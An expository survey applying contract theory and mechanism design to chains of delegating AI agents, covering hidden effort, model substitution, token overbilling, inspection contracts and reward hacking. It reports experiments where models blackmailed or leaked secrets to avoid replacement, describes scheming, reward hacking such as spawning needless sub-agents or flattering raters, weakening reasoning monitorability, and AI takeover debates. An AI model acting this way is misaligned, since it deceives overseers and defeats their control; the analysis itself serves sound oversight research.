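# Game theory and mechanism design for chains of automated agents whose work the principal cannot observe

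## Hidden work, contracts and chains of agents

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on her behalf and cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. Economists developed the theory from the 1970s on, with employers and workers, shareholders and managers, or investors and their advisers in mind. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means that the principal cannot observe the agent's effort or choice of method, as when an employee slacks off once he has the job. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the agent knows something about its own cost or ability that the principal does not. The standard example is a seller who knows that his used car is a bad one. Contract theory is the study of payments that get good work out of the agent despite these problems. Mechanism design is the broader study of rules that lead self-interested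 parties with private information to the outcome the designer wants.

This theory now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because they now pass parts of their work to other AI agents. This creates a delegation chain in which each handover is a link. A party in the middle is an agent to whoever is above it and a principal to whoever is below it.

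### What a user can see

Suppose a developer asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, to look for security problems in the login code of an application. Claude, as the orchestrating agent, launches a sub-agent with permission to run commands, and the sub-agent calls a tool that runs the application's tests. The sub-agent receives the tool's full output. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, only the sub-agent's final message returns to Claude, which may summarize it in its answer to the developer. That answer could look exactly the same if the sub-agent ran only forty of four hundred tests, or reran an unreliable test until it passed.

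Information is also lost as it passes down the chain. The sub-agent normally receives only a prompt from Claude, not Claude's conversation with the developer. If the developer mentioned that the password tests matter most and Claude left that out of the prompt, the sub-agent has no way to get that information.

Most of this work can be observed. Every message from inside a sub-agent carries a label identifying the call that launched the sub-agent, so a developer can log all the messages with a few lines of code. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can open and inspect each agent's thread. But a developer who reads everything saves little effort by delegating. In a chain like this one, "cannot observe" mostly means "does not find it worth the effort to observe". The exceptions are the computation inside the model and any work that happens on another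 firm's servers.

### Agents that launch agents

A recursive agent makes up assignments for sub-agents as it works, instead of relying on sub-agents that a developer defined in advance. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works by writing and running short Python programs. One of the functions it can call launches a new copy of the same model on a goal that the parent agent words itself. The copy starts with a fresh context window (the stretch of text that a model can take in at once) and returns a result, which the parent stores in a variable. The copy can launch copies of its own, in sequence or in parallel. The designers set only a maximum depth and a maximum number of steps per agent, so the shape of the resulting tree isn't fixed beforehand. In one test environment, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, the depth limit was 6 levels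 in training and 12 in evaluation.

The technique improves results, which is a reason to expect wider use of it. With a context window of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the recursive agent solved 95% of the crafting tasks, while a single agent on the same model solved 24%. On 50 research questions that required web searches, the recursive agent solved 40% and the single agent solved 24%, but the recursive agent took about eighteen times as long on the questions that both solved.

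How the researchers rewarded the agents matters more for the theory. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each agent in the tree received a score for success at its own task and, in some runs, a bonus proportional to the share of its immediate children that succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus for the *number* of successful children. The model then learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unneeded tasks. The number of sub-agents and the time per training step grew out of control, and after about 40 steps the success rate on the actual tasks collapsed.

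### The hidden-action model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard two-party model. The agent picks one of several actions. Action $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$; the outcome is worth $r_j$ to the principal. She sees the outcome but not the action, so the payment $t_j$ she promises can depend only on the outcome. The outcome is called contractible, meaning that all parties can observe and prove it, while the action is not contractible. Both parties care only about expected money.

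If the principal wants action $i$, her payments have to satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well with $i$ as with any other action $i'$:

$$\sum_j q_{ij}t_j - c_i \;\ge\; \sum_j q_{i'j}t_j - c_{i'}.$$

The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the job as by declining it. If declining is worth nothing, this means $\sum_j q_{ij}t_j - c_i \ge 0$. Limited liability usually applies too, so no payment may fall below a floor, which here is zero. The principal finds the cheapest payments that induce each action, then chooses the action that leaves her the most.

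*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example in which a miner looking for gold can work hard or slack. A good find is worth 2,000 to the owner of the mine and a bad one 500. Hard work costs the miner 10 and gives a 2/3 chance of a good find, while slacking costs nothing and gives a 1/3 chance. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, since hard work would cost him 10 without raising his pay. The owner therefore sets the wage at zero and expects to earn 1,000.

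Now let her pay a bonus $w$ for a good find and nothing otherwise. The miner works hard if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}w - 10 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}w,$$

that is, if $w \ge 30$. (Rauba and colleagues put the minimum at 100, which does not follow from their own effort cost.) With a bonus of 30 the expected payment is 20 and the owner expects 1,500 − 20 = 1,480. Had she been able to watch the miner, she could have paid him exactly his cost of 10 for hard work and kept 1,490. The difference of 10 is the miner's rent: what he receives above the least that would have made him take the job.

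In the two-effort case, the rent is $c/(L-1)$, where $c$ is the cost of effort and $L$ is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the rewarded outcome under hard work divided by its probability under slacking. The principal therefore has to overpay more when it is harder to tell good work from bad by its results. In the mine, $L$ is 2 and the rent is 10. If slackers struck gold half the time, $L$ would be 4/3 and the rent would be 30.

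The rent depends on limited liability. If the owner could also fine the miner, paying him 20 for a good find and fining him 10 for a bad one would give him the same incentive and no rent. The rent can also prevent worthwhile work. Suppose that hard work raised the expected value of the find by only 15. It would still be worth its cost of 10, but the owner would have to pay 20 on average to get it, so she would let the miner slack.

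Dütting and colleagues report a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz that no payment can induce an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost to the agent. In delegated AI work, if a sub-agent can skip the hard tests without changing the probability of anything the principal sees, no bonus will get it to run them, and the principal has to observe something else.

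With more actions and outcomes, the best contract may even pay less for a better result, and small errors in the assumed probabilities can make it perform poorly. This is one reason for the interest in linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the output's value. The principal earns less with them. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, she gets 3 from the best linear contract and 3.5 from the best contract of any kind. But linear contracts are robust. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that if the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the other actions are, a linear contract provides it.

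### What is worth observing

Bengt Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle holds that a signal is worth using in a contract, however noisy it is, if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome already provides. If it adds no such information, payment should not depend on it. Holmström proved this for a risk-averse agent, whom the principal would have to compensate for needless variation in pay.

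Suppose the mine keeps a shift log that records a full day's work nine times in ten when the miner works hard and one time in ten when he slacks, regardless of what he finds. If the owner pays only when the find is good *and* the log shows a full day, the miner is paid with probability 0.6 if he works hard and 1/30 if he slacks. $L$ then rises from 2 to 18, and the rent falls from 10 to about 0.6. If the miner fills in the log himself and always writes "full day", the log does not reduce the rent.

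A similar problem arises in training. In an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the trained model solved 79% of the test tasks when every sub-agent received only the score of the agent at the top of the tree, and 89% when each sub-agent received a score for its own sub-task. Although no contract is involved, scoring each sub-task helps for a related reason, because the top agent's result carries little information about any one sub-agent's work.

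The revelation principle concerns hidden information. For any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) under any set of rules, the designer could reach the same result by asking each party directly for its private information, under rules that make honest answers an equilibrium. She therefore needs to consider only rules of this direct kind, which makes her search much shorter. An agent that could do a job cheaply will admit it only if the admission does not cost it money, so it usually keeps a rent (payment above its costs).

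The revelation principle sets a benchmark for chains. If the principal can communicate freely with every agent, can commit to the rules, and faces no secret deals among the agents, then a chain can never do better than a central arrangement in which every agent reports directly to her. Real chains exist because some of these conditions fail. For example, the principal may not have time to hear from every sub-agent, or may not know who they are.

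How much fails varies from chain to chain, and so does what is left to observe. The candidates look like this in the example of the login code:

| What the principal might observe | In the login-code chain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Claude's answer to the developer | Skipped work may leave no trace in it |
| Intermediate outputs | The sub-agent's report before Claude summarizes it | The sub-agent wrote it |
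| Tool logs | The commands that ran and what they returned | Long, and useful only to someone who reads them |
| Reasoning | The text that a model writes before it acts | It may be incomplete, or shaped for the reader |
| Payments lower down | What the sub-agent's tokens cost, and who received the money | Another firm may hold the accounts |
| Contracts lower down | Claude's prompt to the sub-agent; between firms, their terms | A side agreement may override them |
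| Identity | Which model ran, and who operates it | One operator may appear under several names |

It also matters whether a party can fake the information. Economists call information hard if its holder can conceal it but not forge it, and soft if the holder can make it up. A log that the surrounding software writes is hard as long as the agent cannot edit it, while the sub-agent's own account of what it did is soft.

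AI safety researchers discuss the same problem under the name "monitorability". The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Visible reasoning has been among the most useful evidence, but at the end of 2026 its usefulness is declining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models and found that many of the properties on which monitoring depends are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

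### What counts as payment for a model

The miner wants money. It is less clear what plays that role for a language model, and which parts of the theory apply to it depends on the answer.

One candidate is the reward in training. Unlike with a wage, there is no participation constraint, because the model cannot turn the job down. The reward also comes before the work, and a model in use typically earns nothing for its current task. The incentive constraint does have a counterpart, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores best, including behaviour that the designers did not intend. The surplus sub-agents in Gandhi and colleagues' work are a clear example, and one can predict them from the bonus alone, without assuming that the model wanted anything.

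Another candidate is the revenue of the firm that runs the model. Dütting and colleagues point out that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token or by subscription, and suggest that a brand could instead pay for an AI marketing agent by results, such as profit or audience engagement. The standard model needs hardly any change in this case, because the firm bears costs, can decline the work, and makes choices the customer does not see, such as which model to use and how many tokens to spend.

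Models may also have goals of their own, and Rauba and colleagues build their argument on this possibility. They argue that a system of AI agents is a principal-agent problem whenever it combines information asymmetry with conflicting goals, and that present systems can have both.

The information asymmetry is the easier half to establish. Sub-agents receive material that the supervising agent never sees, the supervisor's context window is too small to hold everything they have read, and nobody can reliably infer a model's intentions from its parameters. A human supervisor also runs out of time, since checking a task may take longer than doing it. Better technology might narrow the gap, but Rauba and colleagues reply that there would be little reason to delegate if observation took no time or effort.

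To show that agents' goals can conflict with their principal's, Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models pursued aims nobody had assigned them. In simulated companies, models from several developers resorted in some cases to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Researchers call the covert pursuit of such aims scheming. Rauba and colleagues classify it as moral hazard when an agent already works against its principal in secret, and as adverse selection when an agent behaves well until it has won trust and access, because such an agent misrepresents its type.

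The classification is useful because hidden actions call for better monitoring, while hidden types call for better screening before deployment. The argument is weaker in assuming that models are rational in the economists' sense. Rauba and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that developers train models to optimize an objective, but they attribute the conflict to goals that developers did not instil. Training a model towards one objective is poor evidence that it will consistently maximize another. They also concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and the only contract they work out in numbers is the miner's.

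Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, take the opposite view of the AI. Their chain runs from a client to a wealth manager to an AI system. The manager is a full agent, with interests and a fee. They model the AI as an executor that has no utility and doesn't choose whether to take part or how much effort to make. The manager steers it through a specification, which contains an objective, a list of permitted options and rules about evidence. The AI picks the option that scores best on the information it receives. Picking any other option is an error that testing can find.

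In the classical problem, the principal tries to learn what the agent knows, but here the AI also needs to learn what the client and the manager know. Kurz and colleagues split the total loss into parts caused by what the client did not disclose, what the manager mistranslated and what the AI executed badly. They then simulated eight decisions across four constructed mandates with no execution loss, and the chain still failed even though the AI followed its instructions perfectly. Leaving out the client's liabilities led to two recommendations that did not meet her need for ready cash, and leaving out the manager's terms led to two that exceeded his capacity. Wrong weights on the two parties' interests changed four more choices.

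The two positions differ on what testing can establish. Tests reveal an executor's errors because it has no reason to act differently when observed. An agent of the kind that Rauba and colleagues describe does have such a reason, so a bad type would also produce a clean test record. Experiments can settle some of this, since an agent with incentives should change its behaviour when the payoffs change, and researchers have begun to test language models in hidden-effort games. In the meantime, whether incentive analysis applies depends on the chain. Where a firm supplies the model and collects the fee, the analysis can be applied to the firm's incentives, whatever one believes about the model itself.

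### Agency rents and the risk from AI

Around 2020, people debated whether the size of agency rents affects catastrophic risk from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and humanity gradually loses control. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was an agency problem on a huge scale. He argued that it would require enormous agency rents, which the large literature on agency gives no reason to expect.

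Christiano said his scenario needed only ordinary rents. These would make AI systems collectively rich, and the harm would come later, when people had to share influence over the future with a powerful competitor or fight it. Agency models can be used to calculate the miner's rent of 10, but not to predict whether he will spend it on drink or save it to take over the mine. Christiano had the stronger argument on this point, but Hanson's question about the size of rents still matters, because an AI system would have to build its wealth from them. Rents rise when tasks are opaque and complex, and fall with competition, which is easier to create when models can be copied cheaply.

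The older fear, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is of a single very capable system that pursues its goal by means that its designers never thought of. Standard models don't cover this case because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose the miner can also spend 2 on planting gold where the owner will find it. If the owner has not thought of this and offers a bonus of 30, he nets 28 by planting and 10 by honest hard work, so her bonus pays him to cheat. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett remarked that such a model is easy to write down, and that its conclusion is so immediate that theorists have given it little attention; the literature does not prove that such cheating cannot happen. Carroll's linear contracts protect against unknown actions only while the principal measures the value of the output correctly, and planted gold makes that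 measurement wrong.

Two further assumptions limit what the literature can contribute. Economists rarely model a principal who is less capable than her agent, which is the case that worries people about advanced AI. Nearly all their models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the debate, doubted that human institutions could do so against very advanced systems. His doubt applies less to the agents people hire today, because the other party to the contract is normally a company, which a court can force to pay.

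## An agent that secretly chooses its model and its effort

The miner could only choose whether to work hard or slack, but a firm that sells AI work also chooses its tool. For each task it selects a language model and a token budget (the number of tokens the model may use), and the customer sees only the output. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) work out what the customer should pay in this situation. Their chain has a single link, with the customer as principal and the firm as agent.

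### What payment per token rewards

Suppose the customer pays a price $p$ per token, and each token costs the agent $c$. The agent earns $(p-c)x$ on $x$ tokens, regardless of the quality of its work. As long as $p$ is above $c$, the agent earns more by using more tokens. It also earns more per token if it secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it bills for.

A provider paid by the token can also misreport the number of tokens, since the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for three tokens when its model produced "Morocco" as one. According to *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), if every character has the same price, payment per character is the only pricing rule that removes the incentive to misreport. But a provider paid by the character still gains from padding its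 answers and from swapping models.

Customers have trouble detecting a substituted model. They can't inspect its parameters, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions, or mix answers from the real and substitute models to blur the evidence. There are signs that some providers substitute models and some deliberately lengthen output. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 real services and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with deliberate lengthening. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 access points sold by three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a check that the model was the one advertised. On medical exam questions, the model that resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% right, compared with 84% for Google's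 own service. Such checks are probabilistic and don't establish intent. Most resellers of this kind also hide who runs them, so their failure rate is a poor guide to established providers.

The obvious alternative is to pay for results. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues for this, assuming that an AI agent, or its provider, maximizes payment minus cost. Sreenivas and Larson make the same assumption.

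### The share that the principal should offer

In their model the principal observes quality $q$, measured as the percentage of questions answered correctly, and gives the agent a share $\alpha$ of its value. She sees neither the model nor the token count. With a given model, quality rises with tokens and then levels off:

$$q(x) = M\,(1-e^{-kx}).$$

$M$ is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited tokens, and $k$ determines how fast it approaches $M$. The agent's profit is $\alpha q(x) - cx$, where $c$ is the cost of a token in the same units as quality.

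One more token adds $\alpha Mke^{-kx}$ to the agent's pay. This is largest for the first token, where it equals $\alpha Mk$, so the agent does nothing at all unless $\alpha Mk > c$. The share therefore has to exceed an activation threshold

$$\tau = \frac{c}{Mk}.$$

Above the threshold, the agent keeps spending until the next token would add exactly $c$ to its pay. Solving for $x$ gives its token budget, and putting that into the first formula gives the quality:

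$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau}, \qquad q(x^*) = M\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right).$$

The principal keeps the remaining share, which is worth

$$(1-\alpha)\,M\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right) = M\left(1+\tau-\alpha-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right).$$

Per unit, a small increase in $\alpha$ costs the principal $M$ and brings in $M\tau/\alpha^2$ through better work. The two amounts are equal at $\alpha = \sqrt{\tau}$, which leaves her with $M(1-\sqrt{\tau})^2$.

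If $\tau$ is 0.04, the principal should offer a share of 0.2. The agent then delivers 80% of the quality ceiling, and she keeps 80% of that, or 64% of the ceiling. The agent receives the other 16%, spends about 6 points of it on tokens and keeps nearly 10 as rent. If a single party both bought the tokens and kept the output, it would use twice as many tokens (as it would for any $\tau$) and reach 96% of the ceiling. Combined profit would then be 83% of the ceiling instead of 74%.

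An upfront fee would close this gap, just as a fine would have removed the miner's rent. The principal could charge the agent for the job and let it keep all the value, so that it chooses the efficient budget. Limited liability rules out such a fee, and a fixed payment from the principal to the agent costs her money without changing what the agent does.

Now let the agent choose between a cheap model and a stronger one whose tokens cost more. With either model, its profit at share $\alpha$ is

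$$M\left[\alpha-\tau-\tau\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right],$$

with that model's own $M$ and $\tau$. Usually the stronger model has the higher activation threshold, so at low shares the agent runs the cheap one. As the share rises, the higher ceiling counts for more, and there is at most one share, $\theta$, at which the agent switches. It lies below 1 only if the stronger model is the more efficient choice in the first place. Sometimes the stronger model has the *lower* threshold despite its dearer tokens, because it needs fewer of them, and then the agent always uses it.

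The principal therefore compares two offers. She can get the cheap model by paying its $\sqrt{\tau}$ or just under $\theta$, whichever is lower, or the stronger model by paying its $\sqrt{\tau}$ or $\theta$, whichever is higher.

### Trying the model on real models

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curve to six small open-weight models on two sets of questions, 2,962 mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many subjects from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question, and the researchers recorded the percentage it got right within each token budget. The fit was close, with $R^2$ between 0.983 and 0.999, once they allowed for "burn-in", the tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. On MATH, burn-in ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model to about 1,000 for the DeepSeek reasoning models. Burn-in is a fixed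 cost, so it doesn't change how many further tokens are worth buying, but it can make the agent slower to switch to a more expensive model.

The fitted numbers for two Llama models on MATH show how much the principal loses when she cannot see which model the agent runs. Accuracy has a ceiling of 50 points for the smaller model and 82 for the larger, and the researchers set the price of the larger model's tokens at four times that of the smaller's. If the principal could insist on the larger model, she would offer the agent a share of about 0.23 and keep 49 points of accuracy. But at that share the agent would run the smaller model. She has to offer 0.37 to make it switch, which leaves her about 45 points. Settling for the smaller model at a share of 0.14 would leave her 37. She should therefore offer 0.37, which leaves her about 4 points worse off than if she could see which model ran.

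The researchers tested whether an agent would find these thresholds without knowing the theory's parameters. They used a bandit algorithm, which tries options repeatedly and shifts towards those that earn more. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a randomly drawn share and 16 questions, and chose a model and one of 21 token budgets.

| Models the agent could choose between | Questions | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
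|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B or 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B or 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4, E2B or E4B | MATH | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B or 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B or 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B or E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |

Pairing models from different families gave similar results. In all ten cases where the theory predicted a switch, the learned switch point was within 16% of the predicted one. In the four cases where it predicted no switch, the algorithm stayed with the right model throughout.

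This is decent evidence that the agent's side of the theory works, with two reservations. The researchers chose the more expensive model's token price themselves, in most cases so that a switch would occur, and real prices might not produce one. They also gave the algorithm $\ln\alpha$ as an input, which is the form profit takes in the theory (a plainer algorithm showed similar trends but needed longer). The evidence for the principal's side is weaker. She learned by trying 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and ended up close to the predicted one, but against an agent that had already finished learning. It is an open question whether the two would reach that share while both were still adapting.

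Language models did less well in the agent's role. Three larger ones, given the costs and their last 20 decisions, rightly chose the stronger model more often as the share rose. But all three used too few tokens, and two chose the stronger model too often at low shares.

The theory also assumes that the agent knows what its tokens will cost. Sreenivas and Larson defend this by supposing that the agent specializes in one kind of task. The assumption looks doubtful for agents that work over many steps. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig / May 5, 2026*, Jiaxin Pei reports that agents cannot predict their own token costs, and calls this the fundamental bottleneck for pricing agents by results. An agent re-reads everything so far before each new action, so each action tends to cost more than the last.

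### Paying for a closer look

So far the principal has seen quality for free. If she must pay a fixed amount to check each piece of work, her best share stays the same and her profit falls by the cost of the check. She gives up on the contract when checking costs more than $M(1-\sqrt{\tau})^2$, which is 64% of the ceiling in the example above.

The principal may do better by checking only some of the work. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), she sees a free but crude signal, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a proper inspection. The contract specifies in advance which signals lead to an inspection, what the agent earns after each signal if there is no inspection, and what it earns for each inspection result.

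The best contract can be simple. Suppose the principal wants the agent to use the most expensive model, more expensive models make better signals and inspection results more likely, and the signal and inspection result are independent for any given model. Then some optimal contract pays for at most one signal and one inspection result, and for nothing else. The same reasoning applies to the mine's shift log. If the signal and inspection result are not independent and there are many models to choose from, finding even a roughly optimal contract is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every large case.

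The cost of inspection can also cancel the entire gain from the work. Suppose a job is worth 2 to the principal if the agent does it properly, at a cost of 1 to the agent, and worth nothing otherwise. The free signal carries no information, and an inspection, which reveals everything, costs 1. To get the work done, the principal must pay 1 to the agent and 1 for the inspection, so she gains nothing from having it done.

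The principal can spend less on inspection by inspecting at random, but without further restrictions there is no best contract. If she inspects one job in a hundred and pays 100 when that job turns out well, the agent still expects to earn 1 and she spends only 0.01 on inspection. She can always do better by inspecting less often and paying a larger prize. Saig and colleagues therefore consider two restrictions, and an optimal contract exists under each. Under the first, an inspection can only lower the agent's pay. Under the second, the principal cannot commit to a probability of inspecting and has to be willing to inspect when the time comes. In one constructed case, the best fixed plan costs 6.6 in payments and inspections, while random inspection costs 6.375 under the first restriction and 6.315 under the second.

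A more realistic test uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with recorded answers from many models. The agent chooses between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The free signal is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. An inspection costs 30 cents and shows whether evaluators prefer the answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins this comparison is assumed to be worth 2 dollars to the principal. Under the best contract, she inspects only the short answers, pays 47 cents for those that win, and pays 3 cents for every long answer. The agent then uses GPT-4o, and she nets 1 dollar per answer, 14% more than under the best contract in which inspection does not depend on the signal.

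The 3-cent payment for long answers keeps the agent from preferring GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives short answers about twice as often as GPT-4o and so gives the agent about twice as many chances at the 47 cents. Because only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, inspection costs about 3 cents per answer on average instead of 30. The agent receives about 5 cents for an answer that costs it half a cent to produce, so its rent is large relative to its cost.

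The 14% figure depends on the assumed values, but the advantage remained when inspection cost as little as a fifth of the assumed amount or as much as five times it. A bigger worry is that the agent can control the length of its answers, while the analysis assumes that length depends only on which model ran. A provider who knew the contract could tell GPT-4o to be brief, and if evaluators still preferred 46% of the short answers, it would earn about 22 cents on each instead of 5. The principal would also have to pay for an inspection every time. A crude signal such as length is therefore safe to use only if the agent cannot easily change it.

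Saig and colleagues also looked at bug fixing, using success rates from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The principal runs a few tests first and can then inspect further by paying for more. In their data, GPT-5 fixes 65% of the bugs at a cost of 140, and GPT-5 mini fixes 60% at a cost of 18. If the principal paid for success on a single test, she would have to pay about 1,500 on average to make GPT-5 the agent's best choice, because one result barely distinguishes the two models. More tests distinguish them better. At one assumed price per test, the cheapest plan was to run 3 tests at first and 17 more if she inspected. When tests were cheap, it was best to inspect after a perfect first round. At higher prices it was best to inspect after a complete failure, and at still higher prices not to inspect at all.

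### Quality that nobody measures

An inspection may reveal only part of what the principal cares about. A developer who asks Claude for a security check can count the problems it reports, but not the ones it missed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model for such cases. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The model shows under what conditions they are right.

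The agent divides its effort among several tasks. Write $t$ for the list of efforts, $B(t)$ for their value to the principal and $C(t)$ for their cost to the agent. The principal sees noisy measures with averages $\mu(t)$, and pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each measure, where $\alpha$ is now the list of rates. The best contract maximizes

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha,$$

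given that the agent chooses $t$ to maximize $\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$. The last term is the cost of making a risk-averse agent live with noisy pay: $r$ is its aversion to risk and $\Sigma$ describes the noise.

If the cost depends only on total effort, the agent puts its effort wherever the pay is highest. A bonus for an easily measured task then pulls effort away from one that is hard to measure. Holmström (2018) concludes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the principal can improve poorly measured work by paying less for well-measured work. If she cannot measure an essential task at all, the best contract may be a fixed wage for the whole job. Alternatively, she can split the job, giving one agent the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another agent the rest for a fixed wage.

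The fixed wage works only if the agent will put in some effort without a bonus, as many employees will. The firms in Sreenivas and Larson's model pay for every token and care only about profit, so a flat fee would get no effort from them. A language model, which works without pay, may be more like the employee.

A related problem arises when the agent can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Suppose the principal values only effort $e_1$ but can measure only the sum $e_1+e_2$, and each effort costs the agent half its square. If she pays $\alpha$ per unit of the sum, the agent puts $\alpha$ into each effort. The useful effort is then worth $\alpha$ and the two efforts cost $\alpha^2$, so the difference is greatest at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, where it is ¼. If she could measure $e_1$ alone, the greatest difference would be ½. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank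 where some branch managers facing tight sales targets opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts brought the bank about 2.6 million dollars in profit and 185 million in penalties.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang argue that it is a structural result of optimization that no alignment method will remove. Their first four axioms are that quality has several dimensions, $N$ in all, that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. The fifth is that in an agent with many tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add one each.

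The agent then acts as if it weighted each dimension. Let $w_i$ be the principal's own weight on dimension $i$, $r_i$ the reward for it in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent. The agent's weight is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ on a measured dimension and only $(1-\lambda)w_i$ on an unmeasured one. The agent therefore puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. The ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's also predicts which dimensions will get too much effort. For instance, if human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designers would like, the model will flatter.

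Much of this conclusion follows from the assumed weights. The axioms require only that the agent respond to the evaluation. The paper further assumes that the agent discounts whatever the evaluation leaves out, which is reasonable for many systems but open to dispute. The paper also wrongly claims that distortion is inevitable even when the best plan puts no effort into some dimensions. If one measured dimension matters so much that the principal herself would put all the effort there, the agent will do exactly what she wants.

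The claim about tools is only partly sound. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation team that covers two dimensions per tool would see its coverage fall from 36% to 4%. In general, coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion keeps growing, because it increases as coverage falls. They cite their first result for this, but that result shows only that distortion exists. Under their formula, an agent at zero coverage has the principal's weights, all scaled down equally, so the distortion vanishes.

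A simple case that meets all their conditions shows what the conclusion depends on. In it, every dimension matters equally, quality is the square root of effort, and $\lambda$ is ½. The table gives the share of attainable value that the principal loses.

| Dimensions measured | Loss if each measured dimension has the same reward as before | Loss if a fixed average reward per dimension falls on the measured ones only |
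|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the evaluation becomes a minor influence as coverage shrinks, and the agent falls back on what it has internalized. In the right-hand column, the same total pressure is concentrated on fewer dimensions as coverage shrinks, and the outcome is as bad as Wang and Huang fear. Their worry may well be justified, because training that pushes hard on a narrow score resembles the right-hand column, but it requires an assumption about reward strength that the axioms do not include.

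They also dismiss scoring an agent's whole performance with a single number, because one number covers one dimension. Holmström's analysis suggests otherwise. A single score would cause no distortion if it rose with each kind of effort in proportion to that effort's value, even if the work had many dimensions, though such a score is difficult to build. A long list of scores with the wrong weights would still cause plenty of distortion.

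Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, though they say they have not proved it. They propose an experiment that gives the same model more and more tools and measures its quality on dimensions the evaluation ignores. They expect that quality to decline steadily. If the middle column of the table is closer to the truth, the decline should level off and then reverse.

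## An intermediary that hires the worker on its own terms

The firm in the last section did the work itself, but many firms pass it on to others. A freelancing platform finds a designer for its client, and a company that sells AI work may buy part of it from another company's agents. The customer then deals with an intermediary, a party that receives a task and engages others to do it. She may not see whom it hired or what it paid them.

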